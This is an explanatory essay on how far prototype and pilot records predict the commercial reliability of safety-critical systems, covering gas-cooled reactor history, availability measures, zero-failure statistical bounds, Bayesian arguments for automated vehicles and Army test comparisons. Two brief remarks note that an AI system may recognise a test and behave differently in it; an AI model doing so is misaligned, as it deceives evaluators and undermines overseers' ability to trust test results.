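# Whether prototype and pilot performance predicts the commercial reliability of new safety-critical technology

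## What a prototype or pilot record is asked to predict

A technology is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or do grave damage. Before a new safety-critical reactor, aircraft, vehicle or AI system enters full commercial service, engineers usually run it as a prototype or pilot, at small size or under restrictions, and record how it performs. Buyers, investors and regulators then treat that record as evidence that the full-scale version will work reliably and cause no serious accident.

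American electricity companies reasoned this way in the early 1970s. In 1967 the Philadelphia Electric Company had begun commercial operation of a 40-megawatt (MW) reactor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. It was the country's first high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (HTGR), in which helium carries heat away from a graphite core. According to *Status of the United States National HTGR Program*, a programme paper from about 1981, the reactor's steam supply was available 88 percent of the time over seven and a half years. In the paper's account, this success "led naturally" to a 330 MW plant at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, and then, between 1971 and 1974, to orders for ten reactors of 770 to 1,200 MW. Philadelphia Electric itself planned two 1,160 MW units, for 1981 and 1983, each of which would have had 29 times the output of its Peach Bottom reactor (Hampshire, *The Fulton Station project*, 2024).

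The dates only partly fit that account. According to *The General Atomic Company High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Surveillance Program*, the Colorado utility decided to build Fort St. Vrain in the spring of 1965, two years before Peach Bottom entered commercial operation, so no operating record can have supported that decision. Fort St. Vrain had not yet built up an operating record when the ten large orders came. The operating evidence behind them came from the 40 MW Peach Bottom reactor and two still smaller reactors in Europe. The American Nuclear Society's *Fort St. Vrain in Pictures* reports that the utilities cancelled all the large plants before construction, so nobody learned whether that evidence predicted performance at 1,160 MW. The surveillance programme paper attributes the cancellations to economic conditions after the 1974 oil embargo. Fort St. Vrain did run, but it closed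 in 1989 after technical difficulties undermined its commercial viability, according to Gougar's *HTR History*.

### Stages of development

Four names for early systems recur, and the useful way to tell them apart is by what each system's builders want to show.

- A prototype is an early working version that engineers build to test a design. It is often smaller than the version for sale, or different from it, and its job is to show that the design works at all and to bring out its faults.
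- A pilot is real but limited operation, meant to inform a decision about wider use. In the chemical industry the word has a narrower sense: Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, describe an integrated pilot plant as a small version of the eventual plant that contains all or several of its key units. Because such a plant is expensive, firms ask for one only when they cannot get the design information in another way.
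- A demonstration plant is one of the first few examples at the size of a full commercial unit. Its purpose, as a concept note by the International Energy Agency (IEA) explains, is largely financial: it lowers the risk for investors in the plants that come after it.
- A first commercial plant, also called first-of-a-kind, is the first full-scale unit that its owner expects to deliver output for sale. It has to show that the technology can earn its keep.

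Official scales use the words "prototype" and "pilot" differently. The IEA's *Innovation Gaps* lists a full-size prototype, then a pre-commercial demonstration, then the first commercial unit. A European Commission guide, *Technology readiness level*, places the pilot one level below the system prototype. *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the Massachusetts clean-energy agency MassCEC, uses "integrated pilot" and "system prototype" as names for the same level.

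American nuclear law's definition of "prototype" is the furthest from everyday usage. *§ 50.2 Definitions*, in the online federal code (eCFR), says a prototype plant is similar to the first-of-a-kind or standard plant "in all features and size", but may have extra safety features to protect people during testing. Peach Bottom would not qualify as a prototype of the 1,160 MW units under that definition. A prototype in the legal sense is much stronger evidence of later plants' output, because design and size hardly change, but weaker evidence of their safety if those plants leave out the extra protection.

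### Measures of performance

Availability is the share of a period in which a system is able to run:

availability = hours able to run ÷ hours in the period

Capacity factor compares what a plant produced with what it would have produced at full rated power throughout:

capacity factor = energy produced ÷ (rated power × hours in the period)

Suppose a plant rated at 100 MW can run for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, but only at 60 MW. Its availability is 91 percent (8,000 ÷ 8,760), while its capacity factor is 55 percent ((60 × 8,000) ÷ (100 × 8,760)). A seller could quote the higher figure and a buyer the lower, and both would be right. Neither figure indicates how likely a rare accident is.

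A customer may need another measure, generation reliability, which Christian, Vedros and Kim (2026) define in *Dynamic Generation Risk Assessment of Modular HTGR for Integrated Energy Systems* as the share of time with demand during which supply meets or exceeds that demand. They modelled a station of four reactors and two turbines that could produce at most 540 MW of electricity for an industrial customer who needed 500 MW. Its availability was about 97 percent and its capacity factor 86 to 87 percent, but its generation reliability was only 67 to 69 percent. Because the station has only 40 MW to spare, it falls short whenever a single reactor or turbine is out of service. Nobody has built this design, so the figures show how far the measures can differ but do not forecast a real plant's performance.

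Two further measures count failures. The failure rate applies to equipment that runs continuously:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ hours of operation

Availability depends on both failure rate and repair time. Long-run availability, excluding planned maintenance, is 1 ÷ (1 + λτ), where λ is the failure rate and τ is the average repair time. A pump that fails every 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair has the same availability, 99 percent, as one that fails every 10,000 hours and takes 100 hours to repair. The tenfold difference in failure rate matters a good deal to someone whose safety depends on the pump, but the availability figure doesn't show it.

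Failure probability per demand applies to equipment that stands idle until something calls on it, such as an emergency shutdown system or an airbag:

failure probability per demand = failures when called on ÷ number of times called on

Hours of operation are the wrong denominator for a standby safety system's failure rate, because a reactor can run for years without anyone learning whether its shutdown system would work.

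### Output and accidents

A record of past operation has to support two separate predictions: that the commercial system will deliver its output, and that it will not cause a rare serious accident. Evidence about output accumulates every hour, so within a year or two the operators of a prototype know roughly how often it stops, for how long and why. If nothing important changes, they can project those figures forward with some confidence. An accident-free record does little to distinguish a safe design from a fairly dangerous one, because both would usually get through a prototype's life without a serious accident.

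Suppose, for illustration, that a fault requiring an emergency shutdown arises once in ten years of running, and that the shutdown system fails on one demand in 10,000. An uncontrolled fault then happens about once in 100,000 reactor-years. A prototype that runs for seven and a half years, as Peach Bottom did, will have an average of 0.75 faults that require a shutdown. If the shutdown system were a hundred times worse, failing on one demand in 100, the prototype would still have a better than 99 percent chance of finishing its run without an uncontrolled fault.

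Rare combinations of failures also matter more for predicting accidents than for predicting average output. In the model by Christian and colleagues, the chance that a condenser fault and a steam-line fault would reduce output together was about two in a million over the plant's 40-year life. They saw no need to run enough simulations to capture such events, because these would hardly change the average output, and they state that generation reliability is not a safety measure. That approach is sound for predicting output, but an analyst of accidents has to account for these combinations because they often cause serious accidents. The two-in-a-million figure also comes from multiplying the probabilities of the two faults, which is valid only if the faults are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several units or safeguards together, can make the true probability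 far higher.

Analysts therefore assess safety separately, using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from chains of component failures. Christian and colleagues point out that the conventional version, in turn, does not measure whether a plant can meet its customers' demand.

Availability and safety can even move in opposite directions. An operator who shuts down at every doubtful reading lowers availability and probably raises safety. The 88 percent figure also gives no indication of the fuel problems at Peach Bottom. *High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactors Lessons Learned* (Beck and Pincock, 2011) reports that the coating on the first fuel failed and that radioactivity in the reactor kept rising until the operators changed to a better fuel.

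An output record can still provide some evidence about safety, because the same fault can affect both output and safety. At Fort St. Vrain, water repeatedly leaked into the reactor through the bearings of the machines that circulated its helium. A representative of a group promoting such reactors told Nuclear Plant Journal that the leaks caused long outages, but that none of the plant's problems raised a safety concern. The problems listed by Beck and Pincock give reason to doubt that second claim. They include effects of moisture on the system that controls the nuclear reaction, and a failure of the reserve shutdown system to release its boron-loaded graphite balls. Neither led to a serious accident, but both were failures of equipment meant to prevent one. An engineer can learn more about safety from such precursors in the log than from the hours of downtime alone.

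### What must stay the same

A record carries over to a later system to the extent that five things stay the same.

The first thing that can change between a prototype and a commercial plant is the design. Fort St. Vrain's designers started from Peach Bottom, but they changed the fuel coating, replaced the steel reactor vessel with one of prestressed concrete, and gave the helium circulators novel water-lubricated bearings in place of a more conventional arrangement. Some of the changes were improvements, such as the new fuel, which held in radioactive products much better. But even when a change is an improvement, the old record describes a design that the new plant doesn't use. Merrow and colleagues list new process steps, new equipment, new raw materials and large increases in size as ways a plant can depart from proven technology.

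Operating conditions are the mix of tasks, environments, users and stresses that a system meets, also called its operational profile. A chemical plant that ran well on one raw material has no record on another. Operating conditions also include time in service. *TRL Definition*, the readiness scale of the Malaysian oil company Petronas, calls equipment "field proven" after more than three years of acceptable operation, and treats this as evidence of a low risk of early-life failures. That inference is reasonable, but it leaves out wear. Fort St. Vrain had served for about ten years, longer than Peach Bottom's whole life, when its owner judged the repair of a large ring-shaped header too expensive and retired the plant.

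Scaling up can make a prototype or pilot record a poor predictor, even when the designs look alike. Fort St. Vrain produced 842 MW of heat, compared with Peach Bottom's 115 MW, and used four circulators instead of two, each almost three times as powerful. Merrow and colleagues mention that a process occasionally fails in a plant that is standard except for a modest increase in size. Scale also includes the number of units. An accident rate of one in 100,000 years for a single reactor becomes one in 1,000 years for a fleet of a hundred, and a single prototype cannot reveal a flaw that would shut down the whole fleet at once.

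Almost every commercial sale brings in a new operator. For example, Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom, but a different company in another state ran Fort St. Vrain. The people who run a prototype have often followed the design for years and know how it behaves. Merrow and colleagues expect more operator errors when a pioneer plant starts up, because nobody yet has enough experience to write good operating instructions.

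The last condition, how failures are counted, is the easiest to overlook. The programme paper gives Peach Bottom's 88 percent as the availability of the nuclear steam supply alone, which excludes turbine stoppages. Gougar gives the same 88 percent as the capacity factor of the whole plant, which is a more demanding claim. A buyer who compared a later plant's capacity factor with the steam-supply figure would see a decline even if nothing had got worse. Exclusions matter just as much. Merrow and colleagues exclude production lost to weak demand or a shortage of raw material from their performance shortfalls, which is right for judging a technology but would mislead anyone forecasting revenue. Many of the Fort St. Vrain events that Beck and Pincock discuss come from a study that included only events significant for safety, so their number does not show how many breakdowns there were.

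### What each kind of evidence can test

No single body of evidence covers all five conditions and both predictions. Statistical theory covers the most favourable case, in which nothing changes between the record and later use, and gives a confidence bound, a limit that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. Military services test equipment during development and again with ordinary troops in realistic conditions, which shows how new conditions and new operators affect a nearly unchanged design. Regressions across first commercial plants can identify features, known before construction, that are associated with poor output, but they do not cover accidents.

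Case histories of reactors show how a change of size or design made a good record irrelevant, but they cover too few plants to estimate a rate. Records from the learning phase, when engineers are still correcting faults, can test whether the resulting fall in failure rate (reliability growth) continues as forecast. Licensing practice shows what regulators require before they allow each step of a staged scale-up, which is evidence of expert judgement more than of results. Growing fleets of automated vehicles cover enough distance to measure the rate of common crashes, but would need to cover far more to measure the rate of deaths. Comparing an AI system's test results with its performance in use can show whether the results hold when tasks and users change, but the system may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a complication that does not arise with reactors.

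## What a record without failures can prove

Statistical theory limits how much reliability a record without failures can demonstrate. Even if nothing changes between the record and later use, the reliability it can demonstrate is too low for many safety targets.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant average rate r per hour, and that engineers run it for T hours in all. T adds up the hours of every unit, so ten units running for 100 hours each give 1,000. The chance that the engineers see no failure is

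chance of no failure = exp(−rT)

A system with a high failure rate would rarely produce a clean record, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. To find the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance, set exp(−rT) equal to 0.05. Then rT is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

r = 3 ÷ T

If a system runs for T hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ T per hour. To claim a rate below r, they need about 3 ÷ r hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 ÷ r hours in total. For standby equipment, engineers count demands instead of hours, so a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands requires about 30,000 demands without a failure.

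*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means a system with a failure rate worse than the one claimed would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. This does not make the system 95 percent likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

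The bound is weak for a single prototype. The Peach Bottom reactor ran for seven and a half years without a serious accident, which supports only a claim of fewer than 0.4 serious accidents a year, or one every two and a half years, and that limit is far too high to justify building more.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

American and European aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

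Airlines would retire even a large fleet long before its record could confirm a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of suffering even one failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of what the proof requires. Littlewood and Strigini still think the target reasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems and each adds to the risk.

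The road-safety target is less strict but still hard to demonstrate by testing. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), to show with 95 percent confidence that they match that rate. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* equates this to 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for twelve and a half years. By 2020, after years of tests, the developer Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

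Matching the average is also a modest aim, since the average includes drunk drivers. Demonstrating a rate 20 percent below the human one raises the RAND figure to about 5 billion miles, because the test must distinguish two rates that are close together. A vehicle that just met this standard would kill about 43 people during the test.

### Why finding and fixing faults does not close the gap

In practice, engineers correct each fault they find, so the failure rate falls, and they can project the trend forward. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such projections often work for modest reliability targets, but they show that further testing and correction bring diminishing returns. In test data from a command-and-control program, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure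 rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

Faults differ in how often they cause errors. Engineers find and remove the ones that cause errors often early in a system's life. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

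A correction can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. The only direct way to rule this out is to run the corrected version for a long time without failure, which brings back the original problem.

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli took the argument further in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The average time to its first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy on test would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies running together would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

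Butler and Finelli also tested whether the trend in corrected faults could shorten the testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six recorded stages of bug removal. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the target. Even if the trend followed that line perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs they examined, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

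Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because two computers with the same design fault fail on the same input (a common-cause failure). Having separate teams write their own versions of the software helps only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show this at such low failure rates.

They allow one theoretical exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system is somewhat like this, since real demands on it are rare. But a slow system usually takes longer to process each input, and someone has to check every answer.

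These arguments apply to extreme targets and to evidence from operation alone. Neither work shows that such systems are unsafe. A system may well meet a target of 10⁻⁹, but its owners cannot prove that by running it.

### Adding what was known before

Before engineers run a system, they already know how its makers designed it, what checks the makers carried out and how similar systems fared. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that combining such evidence with an operating record would support stronger claims, but they judged the gain too small to solve the problem.

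Regulators have dealt with the gap in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities accept evidence that developers followed demanding guidelines, and do not ask for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for this because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single system needs an extremely low failure rate.

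Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The assessor describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, called the prior distribution, then updates it with the test results using Bayes' theorem. A full prior distribution assigns a probability to every possible rate, and no engineer has evidence that detailed, so textbooks advise choosing a convenient mathematical curve. The choice hardly matters when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but it can decide the answer when there are none, leaving the assessor relying on assumptions that nobody made deliberately.

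Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring fewer prior assumptions. Zhao and colleagues apply it to automated vehicles. For a record without deaths, the method works as follows.

1. The assessor states the claim, that the death rate is no higher than p. To match human drivers, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.
2. The assessor states only the prior belief that the evidence supports: a probability θ that the rate is at or below a stricter engineering goal, ε. In the main example the goal is a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.
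3. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. A theorem identifies the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after n miles without a death. It puts probability θ on the rate ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, because among vehicles that fail the claim, these are the most likely to pass the test by luck.
4. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence consistent with the belief and the record:

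confidence = θ·exp(−εn) ÷ [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

5. Setting the confidence to 0.95 gives the distance required:

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues report that n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, when prior confidence is 90 percent, and 476 million miles when it is 10 percent. The same formula gives the other two rows of the table.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to claim it is at least as safe as them |
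|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | none |

The confidence in the last row comes mostly from the prior. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90 percent sure that it is as safe as they are. The 69 million miles raise that confidence only from 90 to 95 percent. If the evidence had justified a prior confidence of 50 percent, the same clean record would have raised it to just 68 percent.

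The method limits overconfidence in two other ways. An assessor with only this prior belief can never claim a rate better than the engineering goal, however long the clean record, because the belief gives no grounds for one. Deaths also greatly increase the mileage required. To claim a rate 20 percent below the human one after 43 deaths, an assessor with the 90 percent prior needs 79 billion miles, about 16 times the RAND figure.

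The method is practical for modest targets. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle on a farm or an industrial site, where one failure in 1,000 miles might be tolerable. With 90 percent prior confidence that the failure rate is ten times lower than that, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

### What could justify such a prior

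Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop when it detects danger. Such a subsystem can be simple and need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. The assessor would start with the fraction of similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, that proved after long use to have no dangerous faults, and lower it somewhat for caution. Simulated driving without failures could then raise the figure.

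Bishop and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, doubt that this goes far enough for a car on public roads. Dangerous situations in traffic can be hard to detect and to resolve. A monitor's value also depends on the car's driving software, which determines the dangerous situations the monitor has to handle. A monitor that worked well in one car may miss the errors of another, and engineers can find that out only by testing the two together. In slides from 2021, Strigini called the prior claims that would be needed "not commonly believable as of now".

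The track record would also be hard to establish. Confirming that even one earlier type of vehicle had met the hundredfold goal would require its fleet to drive about 27 billion miles without a death. Strong priors are therefore easiest to justify for simple devices with a long history, such as some reactor protection systems, and hardest for a new technology whose prototype is supposed to supply the evidence.

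### Four assumptions behind the figures

These calculations all assume that the design and operating conditions stay the same, that each trial is independent of the last, and that the log contains every failure. Later research has estimated how the results change when each assumption is in doubt.

Developers of automated vehicles update their software constantly. Suppose that version A has driven the required 69 million miles and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor were certain that B is no worse than A, A's record would count in full. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, B must drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80 percent confidence, B must drive about 170 million miles, more than A needed. B can need more miles than A because the assessor's strong prior belief was about A, and only a weaker belief connects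 B to A.

The same mathematics applies when a vehicle moves from one city to another. Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous than the first takes the place of confidence in the update. That confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the stress of an environment well enough to convert one site's failure rate into another's. Testers can select test cases in the same proportions as real use, but only if they know those proportions in advance.

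Trials are not independent when failures cluster, as when a storm makes a vehicle misjudge mile after mile. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who thinks that the outcomes of successive trials may be correlated. As successes accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that whoever checked the results was missing failures.

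The exception is a system simple enough to have no faults, for which confidence levels off below certainty instead of falling. If an assessor gives a 70 percent chance that the system is free of faults and, say, a 10 percent chance that outcomes cluster, the formula limits confidence to about 87.5 percent, however long the clean record.

Incomplete reporting weakens the bound. If the log captures only a share d of failures, the chance of an empty log is exp(−drT) and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (dT), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. On test drives, a human driver often takes over before a mistake becomes a crash, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using the number of takeovers to measure safety instead. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed.

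### When the log does not show what kind of failure occurred

A log can also record every failure and still leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that checks each action a vehicle's driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous action. Telling which happened can take considerable work, because if the monitor brakes and nothing goes wrong, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

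Salako and Muhammad use assumed data rather than a real fleet's log. Their assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that the monitor makes no more than 1.09 errors in ten billion decisions, and wants 95 percent confidence in a stated limit on its error rate. If no failure occurs, missing detail makes no difference because there are no failures to classify.

The difference appears after one failure. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to support a very strict limit, and then makes an error. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred needs about ten billion further correct decisions to restore 95 percent confidence. An assessor who knows the type of error, and assumes that even a good monitor makes each type at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions, needs about ten trillion, a thousand times as many. If the evidence sets a minimum rate only for the two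 types of error combined, no number of further correct decisions will restore that confidence.

The gap arises because a good monitor might make a few needless interventions but almost never miss a danger. If the one observed error is a missed danger, it would be very surprising from such a monitor and much less surprising from a poor one, so it counts strongly against the monitor. An assessor who cannot see the type of error cannot draw this conclusion. The assessor's method is cautious about everything in the data, but the missing detail makes the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest resulting confidence.

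The factor of a thousand compares worst cases and does not estimate how wrong real safety claims are. It also depends on the assumed minimum of one error in 10¹⁵ decisions, and a higher minimum would narrow the gap. Salako and Muhammad say they did not calibrate their error rates to road accidents and assumed that analysts classify every decision correctly. Their result still shows that a method mathematically guaranteed to be conservative can be overoptimistic when the log lacks detail.

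### From limits to real records

Theory is most useful for rejecting claims that go beyond their evidence. If a manufacturer offers 5,000 hours of flight tests without a catastrophic failure as proof of a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the record alone supports only a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 600,000 times higher. The manufacturer needs other evidence for the rest of the claim, and an assessor can ask to see it. A developer can also make a smaller claim, such as a low chance of any accident in the next year. Rules for enlarging a fleet in steps are based on this kind of claim.

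Theory alone cannot establish whether real prototypes and pilots predict later performance, because the formulas either assume that tests resemble use or require the assessor to supply a level of confidence that they do. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial cases in which predictions from carefully chosen tests proved accurate in later operation, at modest levels of reliability. The most direct way to measure how often that happens is to record the failures of the same equipment in testing and again in ordinary use.

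## Military equipment measured in development and again in realistic use

The United States armed forces make a similar comparison when they buy major equipment. A developmental test takes place under controlled conditions, while engineers are still working on the design. In the operational test that follows, ordinary military users take production-standard equipment through realistic missions. If both tests use the same measure of reliability, the difference between the results shows how well the controlled test predicted reliability in realistic use.

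Of the five things that must stay the same for an early record to predict later reliability, three barely change between developmental and operational tests. The design is nearly final, the equipment is full size, and testers use the same measure of failure. Only the operating conditions and the operators change. Reactor histories rarely isolate these two so well, because a later plant usually differs from its prototype in size and design too. Operational tests still don't fully reproduce real use, because testers simulate the effects of weapons, follow safety rules, and finish long before the equipment is old.

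### The comparison of 44 Army systems

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) includes a comparison of 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. A panel of statisticians and engineers wrote the report at the request of the Department of Defense. The 44 systems came from a database kept by the Army's test command, and each had to meet three conditions: it had results from both kinds of test, both results used some version of mean time between failures, and the two tests took place fairly close together in time. For each system, the panel's chart plots

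log (mean time between failures in development ÷ mean time between failures in the operational test)

A truck that ran for 200 hours between failures in development and 100 hours in the operational test has a ratio of 2. The logarithm of this ratio is zero when the tests agree and positive when the developmental result was better. Ratios of 2 and one half have logarithms equally far from zero, so errors in both directions count equally.

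The panel concludes that developmental estimates are often optimistic and calls operational estimates "considerably lower", but it gives no average for the gap. The chart comes from an unpublished analysis by E. Seglie, so outside readers cannot check how testers scored individual failures or how uncertain each ratio is. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

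Part of the gap may also come from choosing systems for the operational test by their development results. Suppose a vehicle's true mean time between failures is 100 hours and engineers test it for 500 hours. They should expect five failures, but they have about a 27 percent chance of seeing three or fewer and estimating 167 hours or more. If officials send forward only vehicles with estimates this high, the next results will be worse on average, even under identical conditions. Selection cannot explain the whole gap, because some of the 44 systems went forward after missing their requirement in development. Repairs made between the tests would narrow the gap by improving the operational result.

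### How often systems miss their requirements

The National Research Council panel collected several counts of how often systems missed their reliability requirements, which are minimums the military sets in advance. Some of the counts came from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office oversees operational tests and reports on them to Congress.

| Period | What the count covers | Share that missed the requirement |
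|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of major systems | 59 percent |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of major systems | 80 percent |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of major Army systems | About two-thirds |
| 2006–2011 | 52 systems that DOT&E reported on to Congress | 50 percent |
| Fiscal 2011 | 15 systems in a separate DOT&E review | 60 percent (9 systems) |
| 1985 to the panel's workshop | 170 systems under DOT&E | 30 percent |

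A miss rate of 30 percent since 1985 is hard to reconcile with rates of 59 and 80 percent for parts of the same period, and the panel does not explain the discrepancy. Some rows count tests and others count systems, and a system can go through more than one test. Only the first two rows form a series, and they show a decline in reliability during the 1990s. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, blamed mid-decade reforms that had abolished military standards and cut engineering staff.

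A missed requirement does not always mean that the developmental test predicted badly, because that test may have shown the same weakness. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) states that poor operational reliability can generally be traced to shortfalls in the earliest stages of developmental testing. In those cases the warning was available and officials went ahead anyway. All 52 systems in the 2006–2011 count went into full-rate production, including the half that missed their reliability thresholds.

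Going ahead with unreliable equipment can be expensive. After seven years of F-22A production, the Air Force had to find another $400 million to fix quality problems and meet the fighter's basic reliability requirement. A former director of the Pentagon's operational testing office estimated that adding 2.4 hours to the mean time to failure of one type of Seahawk helicopter would have saved $592 million over 20 years.

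The latest figures measure suitability, which includes reliability along with maintenance, safety, training and supply. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates three of 13 systems as suitable in the year to September 2025, two as partly suitable and eight as unsuitable. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E rated 77 of 159 systems as suitable, or 48 percent. If each of the 13 systems had a 48 percent chance of being rated suitable, three or fewer would get that rating about 6 percent of the time, so one bad year is weak evidence of a decline.

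Systems can be unsuitable for reasons unrelated to reliability, but in recent years reliability has usually been among the causes. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 reports that seven of 12 systems were suitable and that the other five all had shortfalls in reliability and availability. The *Executive Summary* for 2023 reports that nine of 16 were suitable and that the other seven all fell short in reliability, availability or maintainability. A system can also perform its task well and still break down too often. According to FlightGlobal, DOT&E found that a new airborne radar jammer did at least as well as the old one against the threats in open-air tests, but was unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because of "lingering reliability concerns".

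Future figures may cover a less representative set of systems. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the defence secretary ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. By February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for prototypes. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational tests.

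### Why developmental estimates are too high

The National Research Council panel names four likely causes of the gap, and suggests a change in test design for each.

- Expert operators. Developmental tests often use highly trained people, who are less likely to mishandle the equipment and more likely to notice a fault early. The panel accepts that ordinary soldiers are hard to schedule for these tests, but suggests lending early versions, especially of software, to military units and asking them to report problems.
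- No adversary. A vehicle under attack has to brake, turn and accelerate in ways that strain it, and an enemy may jam its electronics. Testers can use models and simulations to work out some of these stresses and then apply them.
- Scripted tasks. Operators often know what will happen next, so they can prepare for it. The panel sees no reason why they usually need to know. A vehicle runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which may not be true of an AI model, so the script matters here only through the people and the tasks.
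- Simulated functions. When part of a system is unfinished, testers may replace it with a computer model. The panel thinks this may be why faults in the connections between subsystems, or between one system and another, often appear first in operational tests. It recommends a realistic test of the whole system before the contractor delivers it.

Civilian prototypes share these conditions, apart from the adversary. A reactor vendor or vehicle developer also tends to begin with its best operators and a planned programme of runs. But the civilian gap may differ in size from the military one. As Fries and colleagues point out, a commercial manufacturer bears most of the cost of selling an unreliable product, through warranties and lost sales, so it has a strong reason to find faults early. In defence, the government commits to large purchases before the faults are evident, and then bears most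 of the risk.

### Reweighting and the turret

If a test contains the right conditions in the wrong proportions, analysts can correct the estimate afterwards by reweighting. They calculate a separate failure rate for each condition, then average the rates according to how often real missions will involve that condition:

expected failure rate = (share of missions in condition A × failure rate in A) + (share in B × failure rate in B) + …

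Paul Ellner, of the Army's systems analysis agency, gave the panel the example of a vehicle that spends 10 percent of its test runs on rough ground but will spend 80 percent of its missions there. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle fails five times in 100 hours on rough ground and nine times in 900 hours on smooth ground. The simple average is 14 failures in 1,000 hours, or one every 71 hours. Weighting the two failure rates by mission use gives (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.042 failures per hour, or one every 24 hours, which is three times the simple average rate.

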